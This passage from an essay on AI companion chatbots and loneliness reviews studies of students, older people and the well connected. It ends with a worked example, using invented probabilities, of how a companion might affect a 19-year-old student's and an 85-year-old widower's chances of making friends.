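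It is also not clear that these students had little prospect of human company. Maples and colleagues found that the students as a whole, though lonelier than most, felt they had a lot of social support. SmarterArticles suggests that Replika was doing for these students what no human was doing, but it may have helped some of them when they had people to turn to and couldn't face doing so.

Later research gives more reason for caution. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports on a study of users over two years, led by Aalto University. The study found that companions may comfort people at first but can draw them away from important human relationships. The researchers compared groups without assigning people to them at random (a quasi-experiment), so companion users may have differed from the others in ways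 nobody measured.

Suicidal thoughts came up in 18.0% of the highly personal disclosures in chats donated by Character.AI users. People evidently share such thoughts with chatbots designed for entertainment. Zhang and colleagues warn that a poor reply could delay someone getting help from a person.

### Older people who live alone

The ethical case for companions is strongest for isolated old people, but there is little evidence about them. Only 6.8% of the Character.AI sample was over 50. The longer trials mostly recruited people who weren't very lonely, so we can't infer from their disappointing results what a companion does for a lonely person of 85.

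Bennett reports that a growing number of researchers see promising results from voice assistants and AI companions for older people. Loneliness fell slightly among the 34 participants in Jones's study, but all of them had a device, so something else may have caused the fall, such as the researchers' attention or their help setting up the device. Loneliness fell more among people who could make video calls, which suggests some of the benefit came from seeing relatives and friends. Participants also exchanged greetings with Alexa and used it for jokes, games and meditations, and the study can't separate the effects of these activities.

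Paro, the robotic seal, did well in a more demanding comparison, against bingo and bus trips. But rest-home residents may talk about the seal with the staff and neighbours around them. A woman alone in a flat has no one to show it to, so she may not benefit as much.

### Whether the well connected gain most

Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and two co-authors (unconnected with the Character.AI study) argue that companions could widen the gap between people with friends and people without. SmarterArticles describes their September 2026 paper, *How AI companions could deepen social inequality*. People with strong ties tend to use a companion as a supplement, for instance to rehearse a hard conversation. Isolated people are more likely to use one as a substitute, and may then lose social skills for lack of practice. The authors call this a "rich-get-richer" pattern.

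The phrase comes from earlier research on the internet. In 2002 Robert Kraut, who also co-wrote the Character.AI study, reported that internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with little of it.

Zhang Qiyang's paper builds a framework from existing studies and reports no new data. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, fits that framework. Students who felt more supported by AI at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third. But feeling supported by AI also predicted more anxiety about social situations, which predicted more loneliness. Support from people in their lives strengthened the helpful link and weakened the harmful one.

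The Character.AI study fits only the first half of the framework. People with small networks were more likely to seek companionship, but using it for this purpose was not linked to significantly lower well-being for them than for others. Even if well-connected people gain more, isolated people may still gain something. Policymakers who care about equality would object to the widening gap, but an isolated person deciding whether to use a companion needs to know whether it will leave her better off than going without it.

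Users also differ in how they relate to their companion. *Self-Expansion Through AI* sorted its 467 users into five profiles, based on factors such as how close they felt to the AI and how useful they found it. In the table, loneliness and closeness are on scales from 1 to 7, and closeness is how much using the AI made people feel connected and cared for.

| Profile | Share of users | Loneliness | Closeness |
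|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 2.63 | 6.00 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.39 | 5.10 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.92 | 4.29 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 3.40 | 3.05 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 4.05 | 2.67 |

The users most attached to their AI were the least lonely, the reverse of what one might expect from the Character.AI study. But this group had only about 30 people, and the profiles accounted for 34% of the variation in closeness and only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Users were surveyed only once, so people who were less lonely to begin with may bond more easily. Some may also have counted the AI as company when they answered the loneliness questions.

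*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, argues that AI intensifies whatever emotional state a user is already in, so the same AI makes some people's lives better and others' worse.

Neither study sorts people by their chances of finding human company. A widower and a student could both be classed as "intimate-bonded", though the relationship with an AI might be good for one and bad for the other.

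### A widower of 85 and a student of 19

Suppose Harold is 85 and rarely leaves his flat. His wife and his close friends are dead, and his son phones on Sundays. Amy is 19, has been at university for two months and knows nobody there. Both score 55 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, and both feel better after an hour with an AI companion each evening.

Suppose too that the companion makes each of them 40% less likely to make a friend in a given week, because they try less hard. The weekly chances below are invented, and the yearly chances are calculated from them.

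| | Amy | Harold |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly chance of making a friend without the companion | 5% | 0.2% |
| Weekly chance with the companion | 3% | 0.12% |
| Chance of making a friend within a year without it | 93% | 10% |
| Chance of making a friend within a year with it | 79% | 6% |

The companion lowers Amy's chance of making a friend this year by 14 percentage points and Harold's by 4. Amy would wait an average of 20 weeks for a friend without it and about 33 with it. If a friend would end most of her loneliness, three extra months without one is a lot to accept for an hour's relief each evening. Harold would probably be alone this year either way, so the relief is worth much more to him than what he gives up.

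Still, a 4-point drop in Harold's chance of making a friend could matter a great deal to him because he has no friends, and an objective-list theorist might give it more weight than a hedonist would. But that is a reason to find him a visitor as well, and taking away his AI companion would be a poor way to raise his chances.

Amy's result depends heavily on the assumption that the companion makes her try less. If she used it to plan what to say at a club's first meeting, and this raised her weekly chance of making a friend from 5% to 7%, she would have a 98% chance of making one within the year. Dunn's experiment with difficult conversations suggests that this sort of use can help. The risk is that she talks to the companion instead of going to the meeting, especially if she is already anxious about meeting people.

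Age matters here only because it affects their prospects of human company. If a long illness confined Amy to bed in her parents' house, far from other people her age, her position would be closer to Harold's until she recovered. If a sociable neighbour moved in across the landing from Harold, he would have more to lose by staying in with the AI companion.

Even if nobody ever moves in, Harold's AI companion may not care about him and he still lacks a close friend, so its company is hollow in that sense. But it is hardly a substitute, because it replaces almost no human contact. It could become one if his son decided that Harold now had enough company and stopped phoning on Sundays.
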